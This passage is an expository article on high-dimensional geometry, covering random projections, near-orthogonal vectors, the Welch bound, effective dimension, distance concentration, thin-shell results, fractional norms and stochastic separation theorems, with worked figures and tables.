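One can choose the map before seeing any data, since the proof depends only on the number of points. This suits data that arrive one item at a time, whereas a method such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, needs all the items first. Researchers have since proved that the rate log n / ε² is the best possible, so no other method can reduce the dimension much further in general. The lemma depends on Euclidean distance. Such a large reduction is impossible if distance is instead the sum of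 the absolute differences between coordinates.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of multiplication. For the photographs, the table would have 17,800 rows and about a million columns, so each picture would need about 19 billion multiplications. Keeping 17,800 of the pixels at random and scaling up their values takes less computation. This gives the right squared length on average, but it can be badly wrong for a particular vector. If two pictures differ in a single pixel, the sample misses that pixel 98% of the time, and the pictures come out identical.

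The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform avoids this by spreading the differences out before sampling. It first flips the sign of each coordinate at random, then applies a Fourier or Hadamard transform, which leaves lengths unchanged and turns a difference in one pixel into a small difference in every coordinate. It then picks coordinates at random. The number of operations is proportional to p log p instead of p × d, or tens of millions instead of billions for these photographs, although the theorem requires a somewhat larger d. Without the random signs, the transform could concentrate a vector that was already spread out into a few coordinates.

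## Why random directions are nearly perpendicular, and how many fit

The distance between two vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle between them, since |x − y|² = 2 − 2x·y and the dot product x·y is the cosine of that angle. If random vectors of length 1 are nearly always about √2 apart, their cosines must be close to 0 and their angles close to 90°.

### The cosine of two random directions

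Let a and b be independent random vectors of length 1, each equally likely to point in any direction. Christiansen rotates the space so that a = (1, 0, …, 0). The rotation changes no angles, and b is still equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine of the angle between a and b is then b₁, the first coordinate of b.

Since b₁ is as likely to be positive as negative, its mean is 0, and its variance is the mean of b₁². Because b has length 1, b₁² + b₂² + … + b_d² = 1. No axis is special, so all d squares have the same mean, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d. The argument also works if a is not random, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance.

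*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives 1/√d as the expected cosine, but that value is the root mean square. The average absolute value of the cosine is about 0.8/√d.

According to *Graph Embeddings via Tensor Products and Approximately Orthonormal Codes* (2022), if c is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, (1 + c)/2 follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. The density of c is therefore proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. When d is large, the distribution is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/d. *Blessing of dimensionality* connects this with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases, where the velocity of one particle along one axis is a single coordinate of a point on a very high-dimensional sphere.

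| Dimension d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Typical deviation from 90° | Chance that the cosine is between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 39° | 10% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.8° | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.6° | all but about 1 in 10²³ |

### A sphere that lies near every equator

If a is the north pole of a sphere of radius 1, the cosine between a and b is the height of b above the plane of the equator. The last column of the table therefore also gives the share of the surface within 0.1 of that plane. This band holds a tenth of the surface in three dimensions and nearly all of it in 1,000 dimensions.

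The choice of pole was arbitrary, so most of the surface must lie near any given equator. If the bands around two equators each hold more than 99.8% of the surface, they must share more than 99.6% of it, even though two equators on a globe cross at only two points. Being close to one equator restricts only the height along its pole and leaves the other coordinates almost free. For example, the point whose coordinates all equal 1/√d lies at height 1/√d above the equator of every coordinate axis.

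No point is close to every equator, because each point is itself a pole, far from its own equator. For any given pole, only a tiny share of the surface lies far from its equator, but which points those are depends on the pole.

A comparison of volumes gives a bound on this share. Consider the polar cap where the height is at least ε.

1. The cap's share of the surface equals the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that joins the cap to the centre.
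2. For ε up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball, centred on the axis at height ε, with radius √(1 − ε²).
3. The smaller ball has (1 − ε²)^(d/2) of the volume of the original, which is at most e^(−dε²/2).

Adding the cap around the south pole gives

P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2)

*Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) refined the volume estimate and showed that the factor 2 can be replaced by a factor close to 1 in high dimensions.

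### Exactly and nearly orthogonal

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal (perpendicular) to one another, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal, with every pairwise cosine between −ε and ε, grows exponentially with d.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) has a short proof that a space of d dimensions has room for at most d vectors of length 1 that are all orthogonal to one another. Suppose that w₁, …, w_n are such vectors and that a₁w₁ + … + a_n w_n = 0. Taking the dot product with w_j removes every term except a_j, so a_j = 0. This holds for every j, so none of the vectors is a combination of the others, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d vectors with that property.

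Allowing the vectors to be very slightly off perpendicular does not let more than d of them fit. Kainen and Kůrková call this property robustness. Take d + 1 vectors whose cosines are all smaller than 1/d in size, and suppose again that a combination of them equals zero. Let a_j be the largest coefficient, ignoring signs. The dot product of the combination with w_j is now a_j plus d other terms. If a_j were not zero, each of those terms would be smaller than |a_j|/d in size, so they could not add up to −a_j. All the coefficients must therefore be zero, which would make the d + 1 vectors independent, and that is impossible in d dimensions. In the plane, for example, any three lines through a point include a pair whose angle is at least 30° away from a right angle.

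More vectors fit above this threshold, but the space still has only d dimensions. A point's dot products with d linearly independent vectors determine its dot products with all the others. So even for a large set of nearly orthogonal directions, at most d of a point's dot products with them are independent.

### Counting random vectors

The union bound, applied to all pairs as it was for distances, puts the chance that any two of n random vectors break the tolerance below n²e^(−dε²/2). To keep it below p, it is enough to have

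n ≤ √p · e^(dε²/4)

The exponent has a 4, rather than the 2 in the bound for a single pair, because the number of pairs grows as the square of n. Gorban and colleagues reach the same formula by adding the vectors one at a time and tracking how much of the sphere each one rules out for the next.

For ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^(d/400). It is about 7 × 10¹⁰ in 10,000 dimensions but only about 12 in 1,000 dimensions, where the 1,000 coordinate axes are already exactly orthogonal. Requiring 99% certainty divides both numbers by ten. The bound is somewhat low, since the exact distribution gives 30 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions about an even chance of staying within the tolerance, but that is still far fewer than the number of axes. At this tolerance, the exponential factor exceeds the number of axes only above about 3,200 dimensions.

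The factor depends only on dε², so doubling the tolerance has the same effect as quadrupling the dimension. Raising ε to 0.2 increases the factor for 1,000 dimensions from 12 to 22,000. At ε = 1/3, it is about 1.8 billion in 768 dimensions. Luisto gets only 13 vectors in that case because he starts from the more general Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which makes the exponent here eight times smaller.

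Near-orthogonality can also be a problem. Gorban and colleagues studied methods that approximate a target by adding up random ingredients with adjustable coefficients, as in neural networks whose inner weights are random and fixed. Suppose the target y and the ingredients are vectors of length 1, and the coefficients, ignoring signs, add up to at most 5. The dot product of y with the whole sum must be 1, so at least one ingredient must have a cosine with y of 0.2 or more, ignoring sign. In 1,000 dimensions, each random vector has a chance below 5 in a billion of meeting this condition, so finding one takes more than 200 million draws on average. With no limit on the coefficients, 1,000 random vectors can represent any target exactly, but the coefficients can be so large that small errors in the data ruin the result.

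### Kainen and Kůrková's count

Robert Rankin's work in 1955 and Aaron Wyner's in 1967 on packing circular caps onto spheres already implied that large nearly orthogonal sets exist. Hecht-Nielsen and Kůrková conjectured in 1992 that the size of these sets can grow exponentially with dimension. Kainen and Kůrková proved this in *Quasiorthogonal dimension of Euclidean spaces* (1993), where they defined the quasiorthogonal dimension as the largest number of vectors that can be orthogonal to one another within a given tolerance.

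Their proof used the 2^d vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. A simplified version picks one of these vectors, discards every vector that is not nearly orthogonal to it, picks another from those that remain, and continues until none are left. Each choice rules out at most a fraction of roughly e^(−dε²/2) of the 2^d vectors, so the procedure picks at least about e^(dε²/2) vectors. This is the square of the count for random vectors, because a random set fails if even one pair is not nearly orthogonal, while this procedure discards the vectors that would cause a failure. For ε = 0.1, the number is about 150 in 1,000 dimensions and 5 × 10²¹ in 10,000.

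Vladik Kreinovich, in a commentary for Reliable Computing, explained how such sets could compress data. Doctors who record many characteristics of each patient could give each characteristic its own direction in a space with fewer dimensions. If every patient has at most A abnormal values, on a scale where normal is 0 and the largest deviation is 1, this compression changes the squared distance between two patients by at most 4A²ε. The guarantee is useful only when A is small, and neural networks that store many features in few dimensions face a similar restriction.

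The existence proof does not give a convenient list of vectors, but Kainen and Kůrková also describe an explicit type of set in 1,000 dimensions. Each vector has ten coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two vectors with different non-zero positions share at most two of them, so their dot product is at most 2 and their cosine at most 0.2. A formula that is exact only in the limit of many dimensions gives more than a million choices of positions. With 12 sign patterns for each choice, this makes over 16 million vectors, compared with 22,000 from the random count at the same tolerance.

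### The Welch bound and designed sets

There is also a limit on how nearly orthogonal any large set of vectors can be, whether random or designed. Welch (1974) proved this limit in *Lower bounds on the maximum cross correlation of signals* for communication systems, which need many signals that interfere little with one another.

Take n vectors of length 1. For each pair of coordinates k and l, let S_kl be the sum, over all the vectors, of coordinate k times coordinate l. Multiplying out shows that the squares of all n² dot products add up to the same total as the squares of all the S_kl. The d numbers S₁₁, …, S_dd add up to n, since every vector has squared length 1, and so their squares add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n dot products of vectors with themselves leaves at least n²/d − n for the n(n − 1) others. The largest squared cosine is at least as large as their average, so

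largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than d, this is close to 1/√d, the root mean square cosine between random vectors. Random sets are therefore close to optimal on average, and a designed set can improve only the worst pairs.

A set reaches the bound exactly when all its cosines have the same size and the vectors cover all directions evenly. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) gives the example of the four vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, where every cosine is −1/3. Such sets exist only for some combinations of n and d. *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) notes that they are impossible when n is above d(d + 1)/2, and that the largest cosine is then at least 1/√d.

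Luisto searched numerically for good sets by treating the vectors and their opposites as particles that repel each other and moving them step by step to lower the total energy. The table shows his best results in 768 dimensions, next to the Welch bound and the typical largest cosine in a random set, calculated from the exact distribution.

| Number of vectors | Random set | Luisto's best set | Welch bound |
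|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.19 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.034 |

An algebraic construction does better than this search. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, and one exists with 768 rows. Scaled to length 1, each row has a cosine of ±1/√768, or about ±0.036, with every coordinate axis. The rows and axes together make 1,536 vectors whose largest cosine is 0.036 in absolute value, compared with 0.041 for Luisto's best set of 1,500.

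One can add more bases of this kind. Bases are mutually unbiased if every vector of one has a cosine of size 1/√d with every vector of the others. *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) lists the largest such collections among the sets that reach the 1/√d limit. When d is a power of 4, the largest collection has d/2 + 1 bases. In 256 dimensions this makes 129 bases, or 33,024 vectors, with no cosine above 1/16 (0.0625). Splitting 768 coordinates into three blocks of 256 and using one such set in each block gives 99,072 vectors with the same limit, since vectors in different blocks are orthogonal. Among the same number of random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.23.

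Nobody knows the largest possible set of nearly perpendicular vectors for 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1. Luisto calculates an upper limit of about 10¹³⁴ by dividing the area of the sphere by the area of the cap that each vector needs. The method's limits are far too high, since it allows about 10¹¹⁷ exactly orthogonal vectors when the true maximum is 768.

For large d, Noga Alon proved a better limit of e^(C·dε²·ln(1/ε)) vectors, for some constant C, when ε is between 1/√d and 1/2. So for a fixed tolerance, the exponent for a designed set can exceed that for a random set by at most a constant factor. Design helps most when ε is close to 1/√d, where the formula for random vectors guarantees hardly more than one vector, while mutually unbiased bases provide about d²/2.

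## When the effect holds and when it fails

The formulas for distances and angles so far have used d, the number of coordinates, and have mostly applied to vectors whose coordinates are independent and vary equally. Real data are rarely like this. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph have similar brightness, and patients' weights in kilograms vary far more than their heights in metres. Distances in such data can still be nearly equal, but d no longer determines how close to equal they are.

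### Effective dimension

Let x and y be independent Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance matrix S, the d × d table of the coordinates' variances and covariances. We can rotate the axes, without changing any distances, so that the new coordinates of each vector are independent. The variances of the new coordinates are the eigenvalues of S, λ₁ to λ_d.

Along new axis i, the difference between x and y has variance 2λ_i. Scaling the earlier calculation by λ_i gives the squared difference a mean of 2λ_i and a variance of 8λ_i². Adding up the coordinates gives

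mean of |x − y|² = 2(λ₁ + … + λ_d) = 2 trace S

variance of |x − y|² = 8(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = 8 trace(S²)

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, we get

relative spread of the squared distance = √(2/D), with D = (trace S)² / trace(S²)

D is the effective dimension. If k of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, D is k, so D replaces d in the earlier formula √(2/d). One can compute D without finding the eigenvalues, because trace(S²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of S. Any correlation between coordinates therefore lowers D if the variances stay the same.

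Angles depend on D in a similar way. The dot product of two mean-zero vectors has variance trace(S²), and when D is large, both squared lengths are close to trace S. The cosine then has a standard deviation of about 1/√D instead of 1/√d.

| Gaussian coordinates | D for d = 10,000 | Relative spread | D for d = 1,000,000 | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variances | 10,000 | 1.4% | 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
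| Correlation 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at two steps, and so on | 1,050 | 4.4% | 105,000 | 0.44% |
| Correlation 0.1 between every pair | 99 | 14.2% | 100 | 14.1% |
| Independent, variances 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 58 | 18.5% | 126 | 12.6% |
| Independent, variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 2.5 | 89% | 2.5 | 89% |
| All copies of one coordinate | 1 | 141% | 1 | 141% |

In the fourth row, the 10,000 variances add up to 9.79 and their squares to 1.645, so D is 9.79²/1.645, or about 58. The spread still falls to zero as d grows, because the sum of the variances grows without limit, roughly as ln d. But it would take about 3 × 10⁵⁵ coordinates to reach the 1.4% spread that 10,000 coordinates with equal variances give. If the variances fall as 1/i², their sum has a limit and D never exceeds 2.5. The Brownian bridge has this spectrum, so finer sampling doesn't reduce the spread of its squared length.

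The second and third rows show that strong correlation between neighbours reduces the effective dimension D less than weak correlation between all pairs. In the chain, the correlation dies out after a few dozen steps, so D is a fixed fraction of d. For the sum of the squared coordinates, Christiansen gives this fraction as (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between neighbours. For the average of the coordinates, the fraction is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so the effective dimension depends on the quantity being calculated. When every pair has correlation ρ, D can't exceed 1/ρ², so a correlation of 0.1, which is hardly visible in a scatter plot, limits D to at most 100.

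One coordinate with a large variance can have the same effect. In 768 dimensions, a coordinate with ten times the standard deviation of the others reduces D from 768 to 70, and one with thirty times their standard deviation reduces it to about 3. Recording one measurement in millimetres instead of metres is enough to cause this, so statisticians often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing distances.

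A large shared mean changes the angles between vectors but not the distances. If we add 28 to the same coordinate of every standard Gaussian vector in 768 dimensions, the constant cancels when we subtract one vector from another, but the cosines now cluster around 0.5, an angle of about 60°. For this reason, Christiansen subtracts the average of all the vectors before measuring angles.

### Cases that the covariance matrix misses

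The formula for D assumes Gaussian vectors and can be badly wrong for others. One example is the earlier set of standard Gaussian vectors in which about half, chosen by coin tosses, are doubled in length. Photographs taken in dim and bright light differ in roughly this way. Every coordinate has variance 2.5 and no two are correlated, so the formula gives D = d.

Distances can fail to concentrate even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. If vectors have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and each whole vector is doubled with probability 1/2, the squared distance between two of them is about 2d if neither was doubled, 5d if one was and 8d if both were. These cases have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 42% of its mean for any large d. Gaussian vectors with only 11 independent coordinates of equal variance have about the same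 relative spread. The doubling leaves the coordinates uncorrelated but makes them dependent, because a large value in one makes large values in the others more likely. It doesn't change the vectors' directions, so the angles between them still concentrate around 90°.

Distances can fail to become nearly equal even when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, if extreme values are common enough. With coordinates drawn from the Cauchy distribution, the largest of the d squared differences is typically of the same order as the sum of all the others. As d grows, the distribution of the distance divided by d approaches that of a constant divided by the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. In this limit, the upper quartile of the distances is 3.6 times the lower quartile, compared with a 1% difference for Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions.

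Some distributions have a finite variance σ² but an infinite average fourth power. The relative spread of the squared distance is then infinite at every dimension d, yet by the law of large numbers the squared distance divided by d still approaches 2σ². The distances among a fixed number of points therefore become nearly equal as d grows.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general sufficient condition. Choose any positive power p, and let V be the variance of the p-th power of the distance from a random query point to a random data point, divided by the square of its mean. For p = 2, V is the square of the relative spread used above. If V tends to zero as d grows, then for a fixed number of data points n and any ε above zero,

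P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1

Like Koski's proof for the lengths of random vectors, this proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. It does not assume that the coordinates are independent or use any property of the distance function.

For Gaussian vectors, V = 2/D with p = 2, so the condition holds as D grows without limit. Beyer and colleagues include the variances 1, 1/2, 1/3, … among their examples. The first few coordinates do not dominate the distance there, though they remark that one would expect them to. In another example, every pair of coordinates is correlated, because each coordinate is half the previous one plus new noise with a growing range. The condition still holds because the correlations shrink toward zero as the coordinates get further apart.

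The effect fails for points on a diagonal line, whose coordinates are all equal. It also fails for points computed from only two random numbers, which lie in a plane no matter how many coordinates they have. In a simulation with a million such points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stayed close to that of ordinary two-dimensional data at every dimension up to 100.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved conversely that V must tend to zero if the farthest and nearest distances become equal. They assume a sample large enough that the mean lies between its smallest and largest values. The last step of their proof also requires rare extreme values to contribute little to the variance, an assumption they don't state.

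Multiplying each standard Gaussian vector by √d with probability 1/d² shows why. When d is large, a sample of fixed size almost certainly contains no enlarged vectors, so the lengths are nearly equal. But the rare enlarged vectors have squared lengths of about d², which is enough to keep V near 1. Gaussian vectors have no such rare extremes, and their distances concentrate exactly when D grows without limit.

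Durrant and Kabán applied their result to data in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates, as a person's general health might influence many blood measurements. In the simplest case, every coordinate is the sum of one shared factor y and independent noise. With y uniform between 0 and 2, the squared length has a relative spread of 89% without noise and 51% with noise of variance 1, in the limit of many coordinates. Distances stay spread out if the factor influences a fixed share of the coordinates as d grows. If it influences only a fixed number of them, noise in the other coordinates dominates and the distances concentrate.

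This also shows how effective dimension, D, differs from intrinsic dimension, k, which is the number of directions or parameters needed to describe the data. In one simulation, Durrant and Kabán used up to 1,000 independent factors and gave each a random weight between 0 and 3 in every coordinate. Because the weights are all positive, any two coordinates have a correlation of about 0.75, so D is only about 1.8 even with 1,000 factors. Intrinsic dimension can also be the lower of the two. Beyer and colleagues point out that the corners of a cube are isolated points, whose fractal dimension is 0, although random corners are among the worst cases for telling near points from far ones.

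### Convex bodies and the thin-shell theorem

V can be very hard to calculate when the coordinates depend on one another in complicated ways. One example is a random point in an irregular convex body, a solid shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each coordinate of the point limits the values the others can take. Such a point is a log-concave vector, one whose probability density has a concave logarithm. Gaussian vectors and vectors with independent exponential coordinates are also log-concave.

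The thin-shell conjecture, from two 2003 papers, concerns log-concave random vectors x with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. According to the conjecture, the variance of |x|² is at most C·d, where C is the same number for every dimension d and every such distribution. As with a Gaussian vector, most of the probability would then lie in a shell around radius √d that is only a few units thick in every dimension.

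The first useful bound on the shell's thickness was √d/log d, barely less than the radius. Mathematicians gradually lowered it to d^(1/4) and later to log log d. Klartag and Lehec (2025) then proved the thin-shell conjecture in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*. They describe the result as showing that, in terms of the variance of their length, log-concave vectors behave as well as vectors with independent coordinates.

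The following year, Chen and Klartag (2026) found the best possible constant, C = 8, in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof in response to Chen's prompts. Vectors with independent exponential coordinates, shifted to have mean 0, reach this limit. The constant is 2 for Gaussian vectors and 4/5 for random points in a cube. Among convex bodies, the regular simplex has the largest constant, just under 4.

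These results require equal variances and no correlation. Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, removed this restriction by proving that, for such a vector x and any symmetric matrix M, the variance of x·Mx is at most 8 trace(M²). Any log-concave vector with mean zero and covariance S has the same squared length as x·Sx for a suitable x, so choosing M = S gives

relative spread of the squared length ≤ √(8/D)

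This is at most twice the Gaussian value. The bound also applies to distances, because the difference of two independent log-concave vectors is log-concave with covariance 2S, which has the same D. With variances 1, 1/2, 1/3, … over 10,000 coordinates, the spread is at most 37%, however the coordinates depend on each other. The vectors doubled by a coin toss have a spread of 42% no matter how many dimensions there are, so they can't be log-concave in high dimensions.

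The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 is a stronger statement that covers every function with a limited slope, not only the length. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec proved it in October 2026 in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, and they credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. For a log-concave random vector whose coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, a function with slope at most 1 differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−ct), where c doesn't depend on the dimension. Lévy's inequality on the sphere has t² in the exponent, which log-concave vectors can't match in general because the tail of a single exponential coordinate falls only as e^(−t).

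### Other ways to measure distance

Some researchers have tried to avoid nearly equal distances by measuring distance differently. The p-norm of a vector is (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean length for p = 2 and the sum of absolute values for p = 1. For p below 1 it is called a fractional norm, although it isn't a true distance because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) proposed fractional norms to increase the contrast between near and far points.

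Their argument used random vectors with coordinates uniform between 0 and 1. The typical gap between the p-norms of two such vectors grows as d^(1/p − 1/2). It stays constant for p = 2, grows as √d for p = 1 and as d^1.5 for p = 1/2. But the norms themselves grow as d^(1/p), so the gap relative to the norm shrinks as 1/√d for every p. Working out the constants gives

relative spread of the p-norm ≈ 1/√((2p + 1)d)

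As p falls from 2 towards 0, the spread increases by a factor of at most √5, or about 2.2, the same increase as from cutting the number of dimensions to a fifth. For distances between Gaussian vectors, the factor is at most about 1.6.

Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved a general version for independent coordinates with the same distribution. If very large values and values very close to zero are both rare enough, the chance that the p-norm differs from its typical value by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with the dimension d, at a rate that stays above one fixed positive value for every p. Uniform and Gaussian coordinates meet both conditions.

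Concentration can fail when coordinates have a positive probability of being exactly zero. For very small p, |x_i|^p is close to 1 for every non-zero coordinate, so the sum is approximately the number of non-zero coordinates. Raising the sum to the power 1/p greatly magnifies small differences in that number. Suppose half of 10,000 coordinates are zero on average. The number of non-zero coordinates then has a standard deviation of about 1% of its mean, and for p = 0.01 a vector with 1% more of them than another has a norm about 2.7 times as large. When Tyukin and colleagues replaced the zeros with 0.001 in simulations, the concentration returned. They also note that when there are many more vectors than dimensions, many vectors must have the same number of non-zero coordinates, so their norms fall into groups of nearly equal values.

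A larger spread doesn't necessarily make a distance more useful. *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) compared eight values of p on 37 classification problems from 25 databases, predicting each item's class from its 11 nearest neighbours. Smaller values of p gave more contrast, but performance did not differ statistically significantly between p = 0.5, 1 and 2. Only two of the databases had more than 166 attributes, so the comparison is weaker evidence for data with thousands of attributes. Durrant and Kabán also cite a 2007 analysis of fractional distances by François, Wertz and Verleysen as a warning that careless use of such remedies can make results worse.

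### Measured dimensions of real data

D can be far below d, as in Christiansen's climate data. One data set gives daily temperature and precipitation at 2,353,526 points on land, and he used every fifth day of June from 1980 to 1990, 66 days in all. Weather at neighbouring points is similar, so a finer grid adds coordinates but few independent ones. A square map with sides of length L behaves roughly like (L/ξ)² independent values, where ξ is the distance over which the correlation dies out. Christiansen puts the effective dimension of most climate data at around 25 to 100.

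We can estimate the effective dimension D of temperature maps from the spreads Christiansen measured. For Gaussian vectors, the relative spread of the length is about 1/√(2D), and the angles have a standard deviation of about 1/√D radians. The lengths of the maps vary by 13% and the angles by 0.21 radians, which give D of about 28 and 23. Christiansen's own estimate from the angles is between 25 and 50. When he restricted the maps to northern Europe, the spreads grew, and D fell to about 5.

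For precipitation, the lengths give an estimate of about 49 and the angles give about 400. This could happen if some days are wetter than others almost everywhere, because a scale shared by all the coordinates spreads out the lengths but doesn't change the angles. Frequent extreme values would also spread out the lengths more than the angles, and daily rainfall is far from Gaussian.

The vectors must also be independent of one another. When Christiansen compared 45 climate models, a few pairs were nearly parallel instead of nearly perpendicular. These pairs were variants of the same model, such as MIROC-ESM and MIROC-ESM-CHEM.

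Researchers more often estimate the intrinsic dimension, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. Mirkes and colleagues applied several methods to each of their databases. The three databases with the widest range of sizes were photographs of faces (LFW), an artificial set consisting mostly of noise (Madelon) and handwritten digits (Gisette).

| Method | LFW | Madelon | Gisette |
|---|---|---|---|
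| Number of attributes | 128 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Directions with above-average variance | 51 | 224 | 1,465 |
| Directions with at least a tenth of the largest variance | 57 | 362 | 25 |
| Estimate from how easily flat surfaces separate the points | 14 | 436 | 10 |
| Fractal dimension, from counting occupied grid cells | 19 | 14 | 2 |

For Gisette, the estimates range from 2 to 1,465. The first two methods count directions but use different thresholds. If a few directions have very large variances, many others can have above-average variance that is still less than a tenth of the largest. Those few directions also have the most influence on D, which weights each direction by its variance.

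Durrant and Kabán measured how concentrated distances are in gene-expression data and text. In a set of 25 adenocarcinoma samples with 9,857 genes each, every sample had half of the others within 1.29 times the distance to its nearest neighbour, or 1.67 times the squared distance. For 42 brain-tumour samples with 5,597 genes, the factor for squared distances was 2.33. Distances were much more spread out in four text collections of similar dimensionality (4,563 to 13,649 words). They suggest this is because most genes in such data are irrelevant noise, while few words are. Part of the difference may also come from the text collections having more points, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close neighbour.

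## Separating one point or one new class from all the rest

Because random high-dimensional vectors have nearly equal lengths and nearly perpendicular directions, it is easy to separate one point from a very large set. In the plane, a random point in a large set usually has neighbours on every side, so no straight line can separate it from all the others. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always do this, and a simple formula gives its position. Since 2016, Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their colleagues have proved a series of these results, called stochastic separation theorems, and proposed using them to correct the mistakes of trained AI models.

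### Cutting off a single point

Place the origin at the mean of the data. A point x is Fisher-separable from the other points, with a threshold α between 0 and 1, if

x·y ≤ α x·x for every other point y

The separating hyperplane is perpendicular to x and crosses the line from the origin to x at a fraction α of the way. All the other points lie on the origin's side of the hyperplane, and x lies beyond it, or on it when α = 1.

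For independent standard Gaussian vectors x and y, x·x is close to d, while x·y has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about √d. In 100 dimensions, x·x is about 100 and the standard deviation of x·y is about 10. With α = 1, another point gets past the hyperplane only if its dot product with x is at least ten standard deviations above the mean. For an x of typical length, the chance that any of a billion other points does so is below one in 10¹⁴.

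The name comes from the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, which computes a separating direction from the averages of two classes and their covariance matrix. If the data are first whitened, meaning rotated and rescaled until every direction has variance 1, Fisher's formula reduces to the dot products above. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* compares the computation this method needs with that of a support vector machine, which searches for the hyperplane with the widest gap. The number of operations in that search grows between the square and the cube of the number of points, while Fisher's method needs one pass through the data and one matrix inversion. The whitening can be inexact. According to *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), the result stays qualitatively the same as long as no direction has a vastly larger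 variance than another.

### How many points

Rearranging the inequality shows that it fails for a given y exactly when x is inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y/α. If all the points lie in the unit ball, this smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/(2α), so it covers at most 1/(2α)^d of the unit ball's volume. For n points, these balls together cover at most n/(2α)^d. With α = 0.9, the balls for a million points in 100 dimensions cover less than one part in 10¹⁹ of the unit ball.

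Only x has to be random in this argument. The million points can lie anywhere in the ball, even in a pattern that someone has chosen to be awkward. Nor does x have to be uniformly distributed. The theorem in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* allows its density to be up to C/r^d times the uniform density, for a constant C and some r between 1/(2α) and 1. Then

P(x is not separable from n points) ≤ nC/(2rα)^d

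For C = 1, r = 0.8 and α = 0.9 in 100 dimensions, the density can in places be almost five billion times the uniform density, and the chance of failing to separate the point from a million others is still below 2 in 10¹⁰.

A stronger statement is that every point in a random set is separable from all the others. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that this holds with probability above 0.99 for 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions. The bound is conservative, partly because it places each hyperplane at about 0.71 of the radius, well short of the point it cuts off. With α = 1, two uniformly drawn points violate the inequality with probability exactly 1/2^(d+1), so a union bound over all pairs allows about 160 trillion points for the same dimension and probability.

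If a hyperplane can separate each point in a set from the others, every point is a corner of the set's convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains the set. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988) that up to c × 2^(d/2) points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball are all corners with a probability above 1 − c². For 100 dimensions and 99% certainty, that is about 110 trillion points. They also showed that this count is close to the largest possible, so in a ball Fisher's ready-made hyperplane works for nearly as many points as the best hyperplane would.

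David Donoho and Jared Tanner found the same effect for Gaussian points in *Observed universality of phase transitions in high-dimensional geometry* (2009). In many dimensions, even the line segment between two of the points is typically an edge of the hull. They asked which other distributions behave like this. One broad sufficient condition, from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, is that regions with an exponentially small share of the volume do not hold a large share of the probability.

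Points become separable at fairly low dimensions. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, drew 10,000 points and counted how many they could separate from all the rest with the formula. The table gives the median over 50 repetitions.

| Dimension d | Gaussian points | Uniform points in a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
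| 5 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 16% | 27% |
| 20 | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 98% | 99.9% |

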